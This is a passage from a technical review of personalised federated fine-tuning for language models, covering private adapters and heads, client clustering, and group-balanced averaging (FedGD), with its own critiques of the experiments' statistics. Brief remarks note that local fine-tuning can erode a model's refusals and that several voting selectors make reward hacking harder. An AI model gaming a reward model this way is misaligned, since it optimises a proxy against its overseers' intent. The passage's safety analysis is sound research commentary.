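In the experiment on summary length, the model with $\alpha = 0.5$ ranked 91.0% of new pairs correctly for the ten workers in the training data. With $\alpha = 1$ it ranked 93.5% correctly, so the generic term lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. For workers it had never seen, accuracy was almost the same, at 55.3% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 54.9% with $\alpha = 1$. But with $\alpha = 1$, accuracy for unseen workers fluctuated widely during training, so the final figure depended heavily on when training stopped.

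Ordinary DPO scored 55.4% for unseen workers, while always choosing the longer summary would have been right about 64% of the time. The generic setting was therefore stable but not very good. It also learns only from the clients' own pairs, so it can preserve their shared preferences but does nothing to preserve arithmetic or refusals if no pair involves them.

### Choosing the strength for each client

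The formula $\lambda^* = S/(nT)$ implies that every client needs its own penalty strength. Li and colleagues tried this with Ditto. When there was no strong attack, devices with more than five validation examples chose the best of $\lambda = 0.1$, 1 and 2 on those examples, and devices with fewer than four used 1. The main results all include this selection, so they don't show how much it improves on a single well-chosen $\lambda$. It may add little when examples are so few, because accuracy on six validation images can only change in steps of 17 points and the three settings will often tie.

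The language-model experiments used the same settings across clients or preferences. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 for all ten preferences in their main tests. Stronger anchoring helped up to a point, then made little difference. They left adapting $\lambda$ to each preference for future work. In the experiment on summary length, every worker had the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Collins and colleagues tuned the learning rate on a separate group of clients, then used it for all the test clients. Kim and Lee's correction does adapt to each client automatically, but their comparison with other methods doesn't isolate its effect.

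A provider could combine the formula with validation. It can estimate the real variation $T$ from clients with plenty of data, then use that estimate to choose a sensible starting penalty strength for clients with too few pairs to tune their own. A client with several hundred pairs can hold some back to test a range of settings. The method that takes the least compute is to average the client's trained model with the shared one in different proportions.

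However, validating on the client's own pairs measures only how well the model generalises for that client. Suppose the model trained with a weak penalty gets 82% of the hospital's held-out pairs right and the one trained with a strong penalty gets 81%, but the weakly penalised model has stopped refusing dangerous requests. Validation would still select the weak penalty. To avoid this, the provider can send every client a small set of safety and reasoning tests, set a minimum score on them, and let the client choose only among the penalty strengths whose models pass.

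## Splitting the model into shared and private parts

A distance penalty lets every parameter move, at a cost. A provider can instead decide in advance which parameters each client may keep for itself. The model then has a shared block $w$ and a private block $v_i$ for each client, and the common objective becomes

$$\min_{w,\,v_1,\dots,v_N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, L_i(w, v_i)$$

In each round, the clients train both blocks but send only the shared block $w$ to the server, which averages the clients' copies. The method is FedAvg if there is no private block, and each client trains alone if there is no shared block.

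FedPer (2019) and FedRep (2021), two early methods for ordinary prediction tasks, put the private block at the end of the network. Clients share the layers that turn an input into features, and each client has its own head, which turns those features into a prediction. Later methods for language models mostly use private LoRA adapters, which can be added to any layer.

### What a private part can change

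A language model's head converts the features of the text so far into a score for every possible next word. A private head could make the hospital's answers shorter by raising the score for stopping once the features indicate that the answer has stated the dose, but it couldn't respond to anything the shared layers don't detect. A private adapter in an earlier layer can change the features, but with a rank of 8 it can change that layer's output in only eight directions.

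Confining a client's changes to a private head may not be safe. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data left the model able to detect a dangerous request but damaged the last layers, which turn that detection into a refusal. The head is at the same end of the network, so a client's model could probably stop refusing dangerous requests even if the shared layers stayed intact.

Whether a private part is small depends on the client's data as well as on the model. A private reward head that only weights 768 features can rank 300 preference pairs exactly as labelled, mistakes included, if the feature differences between the two responses are linearly independent across pairs. Even a rank-8 adapter on a single $768 \times 768$ matrix has 41 parameters for each of those 300 pairs. The ten or so private weights in Park and colleagues' design are small relative to the data too,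 because they can't fit 300 arbitrary labels.

### Private heads for preference data

FedPDPO, the method that Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, combines a shared adapter with private heads. These are its parts when the model is DistilGPT2, a small model with 82 million parameters:

| Part | What it does | Trainable parameters | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Turns text into 768 features | None (frozen) | Same for all clients |
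| LoRA adapter | Adjusts the backbone | 0.3 million | Shared through averaging |
| Bottleneck adapter | Compresses the features to 256 numbers, expands them again and adds the result to the original features | 0.4 million | Private |
| Language head | Scores each possible next word | 38 million | Private |
| Reward head | Gives a whole response one score | 0.2 million | Private |

In FedPDPO, the private part is more than a hundred times as large as the shared adapter, so each client sends little data to the server but can still make large changes to its own model.

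One round has four steps:

1. The server sends the shared adapter to every client.
2. Each client freezes that adapter and trains its bottleneck adapter and two heads on its own pairs.
3. It then freezes these private parts and trains the shared adapter.
4. It sends back only the adapter, and the server averages the clients' copies, weighted by their amounts of data.

Training uses two margins for each pair. The first is DPO's margin $h$, which compares the language model's probabilities with those of the reference. The second, $e$, is the reward head's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one. FedPDPO adds them:

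$$\Delta = h + w_r\, s\, e, \qquad L = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

The factor $s$ rescales $e$ to the average size of $h$ in the current batch. The weight $w_r$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training, so the reward head accounts for about a third of the margin's typical size at first and 60% by the end.

The reward head changes how much each pair affects the language model's update, which is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $h = 10$, ordinary DPO gives a factor of 0.27. If the reward head also ranks the pair correctly, with a rescaled margin of 10 and $w_r = 1.5$, then $\Delta = 25$ and the factor falls to 0.08. If it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin, $\Delta = -5$ and the factor rises to 0.62. This reweighting might stop the language model from training too long on easy pairs. But both heads learn from the same labels, so the reward head's agreement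 isn't independent evidence that a label is right.

Zhu and colleagues prove two theorems about this loss. The first shows that adding random Gumbel noise to the reward head's two scores and choosing the higher one gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The second shows that adding a constant to the gap between the scores shifts the value inside the sigmoid. The theorems justify putting a corrected margin into a logistic loss, but they don't bound the error on new prompts.

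### How much the private parts helped

Zhu and colleagues first measured the problem on pairs of secure and insecure code, using FedAvg and ordinary DPO. Average accuracy across 11 clients was 87.18% when they had similar mixtures of data and 80.27% when each had a different programming language. In the second case, the lowest client's accuracy was 60%. The same combination of methods reached 84.09% on this data with 11 clients in the main experiments, so the preliminary test may overstate the drop.

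The table gives accuracy on each client's test pairs. A pair counts as correct if the language model gives the preferred response a higher probability, so the test does not use the reward head.

| Clients | FedAvg with DPO (%) | Best rival (%) | FedPDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, film reviews (IMDB) | 76.45 | 80.43 (FedRep) | 85.23 |
| 11, code | 84.09 | 88.25 (FedRep) | 92.80 |
| 3, different domains | 68.30 | 70.61 (FedPer) | 73.44 |
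| 3, different domains, TinyLlama | 72.40 | 74.20 (FedPer) | 76.58 |

TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters, and the other rows use DistilGPT2. Both models are very small, and the tests didn't cover safety or reasoning, so the gains are evidence only of better generalisation on each client's own data.

The clients also didn't disagree about what makes a response better. On IMDB, the preferred response is always the more positive continuation of a review. Zhu and colleagues sorted the pairs by how far apart the two responses were, so some clients had easy pairs and others had near ties. In the code data, the preferred response is always the secure version. The three domains were factual questions, Python code and general instructions. Private heads might help more when clients want opposite things, but these experiments didn't test that.

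Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of the method on IMDB with 10 clients. Without the reward head, accuracy fell from 85.23% to 81.94%, and without the bottleneck adapter it fell to 82.44%. Removing the reward head eliminates more than two thirds of the lead over FedRep, even though the model still has a shared adapter and a private language head. They didn't test a version in which clients share the language head, so it is unknown how much keeping that head private contributes.

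Their comparison also lacks models that each client trains alone. Each client trains 39 million parameters and shares only 0.3 million of them, so separate training is the obvious baseline. The results show that FedPDPO beats several other ways of sharing, but not that sharing beats separate training. Private layers didn't always help in this comparison either. FedPer beat FedAvg by 3.5 points with 10 IMDB clients, but was 1.1 points worse with three.

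Jiang and Sarkar reverse the arrangement in their method, pFedDPO. The clients train and average the whole base model, and each keeps a small private adapter. The adapter is meant to absorb what is specific to its client, so that the updates sent to the server conflict less. Their theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the shared objective, which measures how close training is to settling. In the bound for ordinary federated DPO, one term grows with the disagreement between clients' gradients. For pFedDPO, that term contains only the disagreement that the adapters can't absorb, plus a penalty for adapters that haven't finished training.

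In the experiment, five clients had 120 pairs each. pFedDPO reached a smaller gradient than ordinary federated DPO, but its loss and accuracy were only comparable. Average accuracy was about 80%, but Jiang and Sarkar measured it on the clients' training pairs, so it provides little evidence about whether the adapters learned preferences that carry over to new prompts.

### Keeping a client's adapter out of the average

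Other designs give each client two adapters, one shared and one private. Researchers have tested most of them on tasks with correct answers rather than on preference pairs, so the evidence concerns fine-tuning in general.

In FedDPA (2024), a typical example, clients train a shared adapter with FedAvg and a private one on their own data alone, either after the shared adapter is trained or in alternation with it. The model adds the two adapters' outputs using a weight fixed in advance. FDLoRA builds the shared adapter starting from the clients' private ones, then learns how to combine the shared and private adapters, which requires some data on the server. PF2LoRA adds a smaller private adapter to a shared one.

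Bian, Wang and colleagues argue in their paper on the *FedALT* method (2025, presented at AAAI 2026) that all these designs keep the most harmful part of FedAvg, because clients still restart some of their training from an average in every round. Suppose the hospital's training changes a weight by +0.8 while seven other clients change it by −0.2. The average change is −0.075, so the hospital begins the next round without its own adjustment and has to learn it again.

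In FedALT, the hospital carries on from +0.8. The server averages the other seven clients' adapters into a "rest-of-the-world" adapter, which the hospital receives and keeps frozen while it trains. Each adapted layer then computes

$$y = W_0 x + \alpha_i(x)\,B_i A_i\, x + (1-\alpha_i(x))\,B_{\text{rest}} A_{\text{rest}}\, x$$

A small private network, the mixer, outputs $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each input. In the example, $\alpha = 0.9$ would give a change of 0.70, and $\alpha = 1/8$ would give the FedAvg value of −0.075.

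The hospital's mixer could rely on other clients for a dosage calculation and on its own adapter for the length of an answer, which a single weight for the whole model would not allow. However, the mixer learns only from the hospital's data, so if those data contain no calculations, it cannot learn when to rely on other clients for them.

Bian and colleagues tested FedALT on LLaMA2-7B with eight clients, each with 600 training and 300 test examples. In the first experiment every client had a different kind of task, such as paraphrase detection or news classification. In the second, some clients had the same kind of task with data from different sources. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answers:

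| Method | Eight different tasks | Some tasks in common |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 62.8 | 66.7 |
| FedAvg with one adapter | 62.2 | 64.5 |
| FedDPA | 64.6 | 67.5 |
| PF2LoRA | 64.4 | 67.6 |
| FDLoRA | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| FedALT | 67.6 | 70.5 |

FedAvg did worse than separate training in both experiments, so the missing comparison in FedPDPO's tests matters. The earlier dual-adapter methods beat separate training in the first experiment, but in the second they gained less than a point or nothing. FedALT gained 4.7 points in the first and 3.8 in the second, though the client that turned structured data into text scored lower with FedALT (53.1) than with separate training (55.1).

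Freezing the rest-of-the-world adapter seems to help. When clients trained both adapters, the average score in the first experiment fell from 67.6 to 65.8, even with twice as many trainable adapter parameters. It fell to 63.6 with the same number of adapter parameters as FedALT. The learned mixer also beat two fixed weights, and a private mixer beat one averaged across clients.

Like FedPDPO, FedALT averages an adapter's two matrices separately, and *RBLA+* (2026) describes the resulting error as a central difficulty of federated LoRA. In an extreme case, one client has $B = A = 1$ and another has $B = A = -1$. Both make the same update, $BA = 1$, but the averaged factors are both zero, so their product is too. In FedAvg, clients restart from a common adapter every round, which limits how far their factors can drift apart. FedALT's clients never restart this way, so its rest-of-the-world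 adapter may lose information that the clients have in common.

Avoiding the mismatch doesn't guarantee a good result. FFA-LoRA gives all clients the same random, frozen $A$ and averages only $B$, which makes the average exact. In Bian and colleagues' first experiment, it scored 55.5, the lowest score of any method, while FedSA-LoRA, which shares $A$ but keeps $B$ private, scored 63.5.

### Learning how much each client should adapt

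All these methods give every client a private part of the same size. In *FedP2EFT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the clients instead learn together how much adaptation each one needs and in which layers. They share a small network that configures adapters, and each client then trains its own adapter from scratch.

The method replaces the usual product $BA$ with $B\Lambda A$, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales, one for each direction of the adapter. The small network predicts these scales from the mean and spread of a client's features at each layer. During federated training, each client adapts its model starting from the predicted scales, and a penalty shrinks the scale of any direction the adapter doesn't use heavily. The client then trains the network to predict the resulting scales, and the server averages the clients' networks.

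For a new client, the network predicts the scales, and the client keeps the largest ones up to a fixed total rank, so some layers may get no adapter. The client then trains $A$ and $B$ on its own data with the scales frozen.

Lee and colleagues tested this with clients who used different languages. In one test, models classified news articles in 16 African and other languages. For clients who had taken no part in the federated training, FedP2EFT with an average rank of 2 per layer reached 58.3% accuracy in Tigrinya, against 41.9% for ordinary LoRA of the same rank. In English, which the base model already handled well, both methods reached about 90.7%. FedP2EFT did best for these new clients in 15 of the 16 languages at rank 2 and in 12 at rank 16, so its advantage shrank a little as the adapters grew.

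The network learned less about individual clients than it was meant to. For a given task and base model, it put the adapters in the same layers whatever the language, and only the sizes of the scales differed. It also did badly on languages that a client used only occasionally. In a test of written answers, none of the newcomers used French as their main language, and the newcomers' French scores were mostly well below those of ordinary LoRA. The test had very few French examples, but the result makes sense because the predicted scales describe the client's data as a whole and mostly reflect its main language. A hospital with one small specialist ward could have the same problem.

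### Does a small private part prevent overfitting?

It seems natural that a client with few data should get a small adapter, since a larger one can memorise more. If that is right, accuracy on new prompts should first rise with rank and then fall. These are the available test results, in percentages:

| Adapter and test | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
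| Private, ordinary LoRA: sentence pairs in 15 languages | 47.5 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 63.4 | – | – |
| Private, FedP2EFT: the same sentence pairs | 58.4 | 63.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 | – | – |
| Shared, FedPDPO: preference pairs | – | 86.5 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 88.6 |

The first two rows average Lee and colleagues' results over languages. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is unrelated to another. Each client started with a model already trained with FedDPA and had only about 100 training examples. Accuracy with ordinary LoRA still rose with each increase in adapter size, so the smallest adapters were apparently learning too little.

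Part of that rise may come from models learning which label their client used most, since Lee and colleagues deliberately gave clients different proportions of the three labels. This shortcut also works on the client's own test data, so it isn't overfitting as defined here, but it would fail if the proportions changed.

Their results for written answers are less regular. For seen clients, ordinary LoRA scored highest in Spanish at ranks 4 and 8 and lower at rank 16, while its score in Portuguese kept rising. For newcomers writing in English, LoRA scored highest at rank 4 and lowest at rank 16. There were only eight newcomers, so these differences are at best a hint of overfitting.

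FedPDPO's row is weaker evidence, because it varies the shared adapter while the much larger private part stays the same. Zhu and colleagues report a dip at rank 16, with an average of 86.83%, but the five scores in that row average 87.23%, so there is no dip. When they varied the private parts, a reward head with 512 hidden units did slightly worse than one with 256, which they attribute to overfitting, while changing the size of the bottleneck adapter made almost no difference. All these figures are the best test accuracy from any round, so they would not show if a model improved and then overfitted.

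Jiang and Sarkar varied the rank of a private adapter on preference data from 2 to 16. Accuracy on the training pairs was between 78% and 82%, highest at rank 4 and lowest at rank 16. They suggest that a larger adapter needs more than the three training steps a client took in each round. This is more plausible than overfitting, which would have raised the training accuracy at rank 16.

Two methods from September 2026 make opposite choices about how much freedom to give the private part. *Breaking the Structural Identity* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) has clients share the adapter's directions and personalise only the strength of each, so a rank-8 adapter would have eight private numbers per matrix. In *FedLAFP*, Yi, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that the shared part should be compact but the private part should be able to change a matrix in every direction. Both papers report better results than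 earlier methods. FedLAFP's main tests were on images, with 16 training examples per class divided among 12 clients. It beat the best competing method by 1.3 percentage points on average, so the extra freedom in the private part didn't hurt even with few examples.

Rank and number of parameters are also different measures of size. FedLAFP builds each private update from fixed random matrices and trains only scaling factors. With random matrices of rank 64, it would train 9,984 numbers for a $768 \times 768$ matrix, which is fewer than a rank-8 LoRA adapter has. The update could still have full rank, so a limit on rank alone doesn't determine how easily a client can memorise its data.

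The effect of data size is harder to isolate. Zhu and colleagues divided the same 9,000 IMDB training pairs among 10 clients instead of three, which reduced each client's share from 3,000 pairs to about 900. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.2% for FedPDPO and from 82.7% to 76.5% for FedAvg. But each client's pairs also covered a narrower range of difficulty, which could also have lowered accuracy. A proper test would vary private rank and the number of pairs separately, keep the clients' preferences fixed, and follow accuracy on new pairs to the end of training.

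Shifts in the test data may matter more than either. Jiang and Lin (2022), in *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning*, found that earlier personalised models had problems when a client's images changed after training, and proposed adjusting the head while the model is in use. For language models, *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026) keeps several adapters for different tasks and sends each new input to the one whose training examples it most resembles. Choosing only among the client's own adapters works better while its tasks stay the same, but when new tasks appear it is better to choose among all the clients' adapters, because another client may already have trained a suitable one. If the hospital opened a paediatric ward, it could borrow an adapter from a children's hospital, and changing the rank of its own adapter would not have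 the same effect.

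## Grouping clients or giving all of them one starting point

Borrowing an adapter from a children's hospital works because the two hospitals need similar things. A provider can use such similarities from the start by letting hospitals train one model together and law firms another. Alternatively, it can have all clients train a single model, which won't suit any of them, and then give each client a short round of training on its own pairs.

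### Finding the groups

The server can't see the clients' data, so it needs an indirect way to tell who belongs together. Ghosh and Yin (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, proposed the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA). The server keeps $K$ models $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$. Each client joins the model that fits its data best, the clients in each group train their model together, and then everyone chooses again. In the notation of the common objective, this tries to minimise

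$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \,\min_{k}\, L_i(\phi_k)$$

Choosing each client's group and training the group models depend on each other, so a bad start can lead to bad groups. Ghosh and Yin prove that IFCA converges fast for strongly convex losses, but only from a good starting point. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) notes that IFCA's error rate depends on very few clients starting in the wrong group. In experiments, random starting points with several restarts also worked.

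IFCA also needs the number of groups as an input. In a test on synthetic regression data with five groups, *Your Data, My Model* (2024) set this number to two, and IFCA did much worse than a method that doesn't need the number.

### Groups that vote on a single model

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, applied this idea to preference pairs in a method called FedBiscuit. In place of a reward model, clients train a binary selector, a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs which response is better. Training goes like this:

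1. The server trains each selector in turn for 50 rounds with randomly chosen clients, so that the selectors end up slightly different.
2. It sends all the selectors to every client. Each client computes their average loss on pairs it has held back and joins the selector with the lowest loss.
3. If some groups are larger than others, the server moves surplus clients to their next-best selector until the group sizes differ by at most one. Otherwise a selector might attract hardly any clients.
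4. The clients train their own group's selector, and the server averages the results within each group. Steps 2 and 3 recur at regular intervals.

The clients are grouped, but they all receive the same language model. The language model writes several responses to each of the server's own prompts. The selectors vote on every pair of responses, the majority vote becomes the label, and the server trains one language model on these labels with DPO. This was meant to capture what clients have in common. Using several selectors also makes reward hacking harder, because a response that exploits a flaw in one selector may not get the others' votes.

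Majority voting discards the preferences of clients in the minority. If two selectors have learned the hospitals' preference for short answers and one has learned the law firms' preference for long ones, the short answer wins every vote. A shared reward model would at least reflect that the short answer wins only some of the time. After the vote, the labels are perfectly consistent, so DPO has no finite target for how strongly to favour the short answer.

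The benefit of grouping was also unclear in Wu and colleagues' own tests. On Reddit summaries, they combined three sizes of selector with two language models, and one selector beat three in four of the six combinations. They attribute this to the fact that the people who compared the summaries met from time to time to reach a consensus. On general questions, they measured how often a model's answer beat GPT-4's. The best LLaMA-2 model with three selectors won 5.63% of the time, against 5.25% for the best with one. With Gemma, one selector did better than three, at 4.58% against 4.14%. The reported uncertainties are about 0.3 percentage points.

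### Groups for different tasks

The case for grouping clients is stronger when they have different tasks. *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FedLEASE, a method in which every client first trains its own LoRA adapter briefly. The server then compares the adapters' $B$ matrices, which start at zero and so reflect only each client's training. Clients with the same task had similar $B$ matrices, while the $A$ matrices showed no clear pattern.

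To choose the number of groups, the server tries several and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score. For one client, this score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the client's average distance from the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, the score is 0.75, which means the client fits its group well. The search begins at two groups, so FedLEASE can never find that one is enough.

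Each group trains one adapter, or expert. A client trains only its own group's expert, but a small network sets how much to draw on the other experts for each input. In a test with 16 clients and four language-understanding tasks, four group experts reached an average accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 80.7% for sixteen separate experts and 82.0% for a single shared adapter, or 83.8% when the shared adapter had four times the rank. An IFCA baseline, whose groups can't use each other's adapters, reached 84.5%.

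These clients had different tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing, rather than opposite answers to the same question. The single shared adapter was also tested without any local training for each client, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have worked as a starting point.

### Starting from a model that suits nobody

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues tested that second use of a shared model on clients with opposed preferences. They collected 52,000 prompts and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write two responses to each. In half the pairs, one response was elementary and the other was at PhD level, and in the other half, only one was humorous. Forty simulated clients formed four groups of ten, one for each combination of tastes, and each client had 1,200 pairs for training and 50 for testing. Groups that shared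 one taste agreed on about half the pairs, and groups that shared neither disagreed on all of them.

Kim and colleagues then trained reward models as three kinds of starting point, using Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters and LoRA adapters. They trained the pooled model on all the clients' pairs on one server. They also trained the group models centrally, one for each true group, which a real provider couldn't do without knowing the groups. The averaged model came from 200 rounds of FedAvg, with five clients per round and 30 local steps each. Every client then trained its starting model on its own pairs for ten steps.

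| Starting point | Accuracy before local training (%) | After 10 steps (%) | Average margin when right / wrong, before | Initially wrong pairs that 10 steps corrected (%) | Gradient quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 50.45 | 52.15 | +16.0 / −15.8 | 21 | 1.14 |
| True-group models | 92.20 | 91.45 | +22.9 / −12.4 | 26 | 0.86 |
| Averaged model (FedAvg) | 50.40 | 93.45 | +2.4 / −2.3 | 92 | 0.10 |

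The averaged model started at chance level but overtook models trained on the correct groups. Ten steps with 16 pairs each use only 160 pairs, which even a small client might have.

The lead after ten steps is only 40 of 2,000 test pairs, though, and in a second experiment with 400 rounds of training the two results were almost equal, at 92.45% and 92.15%. The difference was clearer after 80 steps of local training, when the averaged model reached 94.70% and the group models 91.60%.

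An earlier version of this work, in *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models*, compared the averaged model with group models also trained by FedAvg, using the true groups and the same total amount of client work. The group models were better before local training, but the averaged model again overtook them after a few steps, so federated training alone doesn't explain the averaged model's advantage.

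### Shared features and cancelled directions

Kim and colleagues explain the result by a split much like Park and colleagues' between shared features and private weights. Averaging strengthens the ability to recognise humour, because all clients benefit from it, but cancels out the clients' preferences for or against humour, because they disagree. Each client can then quickly relearn its preference from its own pairs.

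In a toy reward model with two parameters, the humorous answer outscores the plain one by $uv$, where $u$ is how strongly the model detects humour and $v$ is how much it rewards it. Two clients with opposite tastes both start from $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, with a learning rate of 1. The first step moves $v$ to +0.5 for one client and −0.5 for the other, but leaves $u$ at 1. In the second step, $u$ rises to 1.19 for both, because detecting humour better now helps the model fit either client's taste. Averaging the two models gives $u = 1.19$ and $v = 0$. The averaged model still scores the two answers equally, but a client's next local step will move $v$ by 0.59, compared with 0.5 in the first step.

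If the server averages after one local step, the two clients' changes to $v$ cancel out and neither has changed $u$, so the model stays the same. Pooled training fails for the same reason, since the opposing gradients cancel at every step. Kim and colleagues similarly found that the averaged model's advantage over the pooled one grew as they increased the number of local steps per round from 1 to 30. The advantage mostly disappeared when the learning rate was ten times smaller. Each client's model apparently has to move some distance towards that client's preferences before averaging helps.

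The real pooled model was right only half the time, but its margins on individual pairs were large, not near zero as this example would suggest. This may be because it fitted contradictory labels one pair at a time.

The averaged model also learned from more data than each group model did (48,000 pairs from all 40 clients, against 12,000). Having four times as many examples could have helped it detect style better, which could explain part of its lead after 80 steps even without any benefit from cancellation.

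### Measuring flatness

To see why ten steps were enough, Kim and colleagues used the gradient quotient, a measure from earlier work on how to initialise neural networks. Let $g$ be the gradient of a client's loss at the starting parameters $\theta$, and $\eta$ the size of the step. For a layer with $d$ trainable parameters, the quotient is

$$\mathrm{GQ} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\frac{g_j(\theta - \eta g)}{g_j(\theta)} - 1\right|$$

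It compares each parameter's gradient before and after one step. A gradient that falls from 2.0 to 1.8 contributes 0.1, and one that falls to zero contributes 1. For a single parameter with a quadratic loss of curvature $h$, the quotient is $\eta h$. A low value therefore means that the loss is flat relative to the step size and that the next step will continue in much the same direction.

The averaged model's quotient was 0.10, about a ninth of the group models' and an even smaller fraction of the pooled model's. The gap was widest in the first 16 of the 24 layers, where Kim and colleagues expect the model to detect the style of an answer. This fits their account but doesn't confirm it, because a low quotient shows only that gradients change slowly, not which features a layer has learned.

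The quotient divides by each parameter's initial gradient, so a parameter that hardly needs to move can contribute a large value. A group model that already gets 92% of pairs right has many such parameters. Its higher quotient therefore doesn't necessarily mean it would be hard to improve.

The shares of corrected pairs are also not quite comparable. The group models were wrong on only 156 test pairs, probably the most difficult ones, while the averaged model was wrong on 992, including many easy pairs that it got only slightly wrong. Correcting 92% of the larger set is therefore less impressive than it looks next to correcting 26% of the smaller one. Final accuracy on the whole test set is the fairer comparison, and it differs by a few points.

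### Unequal groups

The cancellation works best when opposing clients have equal weight. Kim and colleagues changed the group sizes to 15, 15, 5 and 5, so that 30 clients preferred elementary answers and 10 preferred PhD-level ones. After 200 rounds, the averaged model was right on 61.80% of pairs, and on 61.75% after ten steps of local training. Before local training, it was right on 98% of pairs for clients who liked elementary, humorous answers and about 10% for those with the opposite tastes.

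A single step of local training would still have improved the margin on 97% of the wrong pairs. But the average margin on those pairs was −27, compared with −2.3 when the groups were equal, so ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

More rounds of federated training largely removed the problem. After 400 rounds instead of 200, the averaged model reached 90.55% with ten local steps and 93.80% with 80. Imbalance therefore slowed learning more than it prevented it, probably because majority clients produce small gradients once the model fits them well, while the minority's large errors keep producing large ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best shared margin for a 75:25 split is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, which is much closer to zero than 27. The model's accuracy before local training also fell from 61.80% to 55.60% with the extra rounds, as expected if it were coming to favour the majority's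 preferences less.

Unequal group sizes don't always cause this problem. The earlier version of the work used groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5, and the single averaged model was still the best starting point after 200 rounds. Even with these group sizes, 20 clients preferred elementary answers and 20 preferred PhD-level ones, and they were also evenly split over humour. The problem seems to depend on how many clients are on each side of a particular disagreement.

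### Balancing the average

Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing), uses groups to correct the average. With a budget of 400 rounds, it works in three stages:

1. For 200 rounds, the server searches for groups. It keeps four temporary models and a common reference. Every 20 rounds, each client joins the temporary model with the lowest loss on its held-back pairs, and the server resets all four models to the reference so that they don't retain the tastes of former members.
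2. The server fixes the groups, discards these models and trains a new reward model from scratch for the other 200 rounds. It samples clients so that each group is equally represented, however small it is.
3. Every client receives this one reward model and trains it on its own pairs.

The second stage uses hierarchical averaging. Within a group, clients with more data get more weight, but each group's average then counts equally. Suppose three hospitals form one group and a law firm forms another, all with the same amount of data. If the hospitals move a parameter by +1 and the law firm moves it by −1, FedAvg would change the parameter by +0.5, while hierarchical averaging would leave it unchanged.

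Starting the second stage from scratch matters because early, mistaken groupings affected the reference. When Kim and colleagues continued from the reference, accuracy after ten local steps was 87.95% instead of 94.55% with equal groups, and 91.00% instead of 92.35% with unequal ones.

These are the results after 400 rounds, as average accuracy over clients in percentages. The last two columns come from real annotators.

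| Method | Equal groups, 10 steps | Equal groups, 80 steps | Unequal groups, 10 steps | Unequal groups, 80 steps | Real, before | Real, 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 49.95 | 58.05 | 51.30 | 58.70 | 51.24 | 54.59 |
| Pooled model | 53.70 | 55.40 | 56.90 | 62.60 | 58.06 | 61.00 |
| True-group models | 92.15 | 91.60 | 91.70 | 91.60 | – | – |
| FedBiscuit's groups | 66.90 | 71.45 | 77.85 | 80.80 | 59.12 | 57.06 |
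| FedAvg | 92.45 | 94.70 | 90.55 | 93.80 | 60.82 | 63.00 |
| FedGD | 94.55 | 94.30 | 92.35 | 93.75 | 60.59 | 64.41 |

On the simulated clients, FedGD was ahead of FedAvg after ten steps but not after 80. Balancing is therefore mainly useful when clients can do very little local training or when the provider can't run many rounds.

FedGD doesn't need to find the true groups. With two groups instead of four, it separated clients who liked elementary answers from those who liked PhD-level ones and ignored humour, on which the clients were evenly split anyway. Accuracy after ten steps was 91.0% with two groups, 92.8% with three and 92.4% with four. (The version with two groups had the lowest gradient quotient of the three, so a flatter start didn't mean higher accuracy here.)

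FedBiscuit's poor results are weaker evidence against grouping than they seem, because its averaging rule changes each group's model very little per round. Here each client started from its group's selector, without the vote. The rule weights a client's update by that client's share of all the data and keeps the old model for the rest. With 40 equally large clients, that share is 2.5%. Five clients train per round, so on average just over one of them belongs to a given group, and the group's model moves only about 3% of the way towards its clients' versions, whereas FedAvg moves all the way. The true-group models are therefore a better test of whether groups help.

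### A gap of 24 pairs

The real data consisted of 144,502 comparisons of Reddit summaries by 34 annotators. After 240 local steps, FedGD was right on 64.41% of test pairs and FedAvg on 63.00%, a difference of 24 pairs out of 1,700 (50 per annotator). Each result comes from a single training run.

The standard error of a single accuracy near 64% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{1700}} \approx 0.012$$

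or 1.2 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.6 points, and a 95% interval for FedGD's advantage would run from −1.8 to +4.6. Such a gap could easily be due to chance.

Both models answered the same pairs, which can make the comparison more precise. Only pairs that exactly one model got right affect the gap. If there are $m$ of these, the standard error of the gap is roughly $\sqrt{m}$ pairs, so a gap of 24 pairs is statistically significant at the 5% level only if $m$ is at most about 150, or 9% of the test set. Kim and colleagues don't report $m$, but two separately trained models with accuracies near 64% could well differ on more pairs than that. A second training run might also move either result by a percentage point or more.

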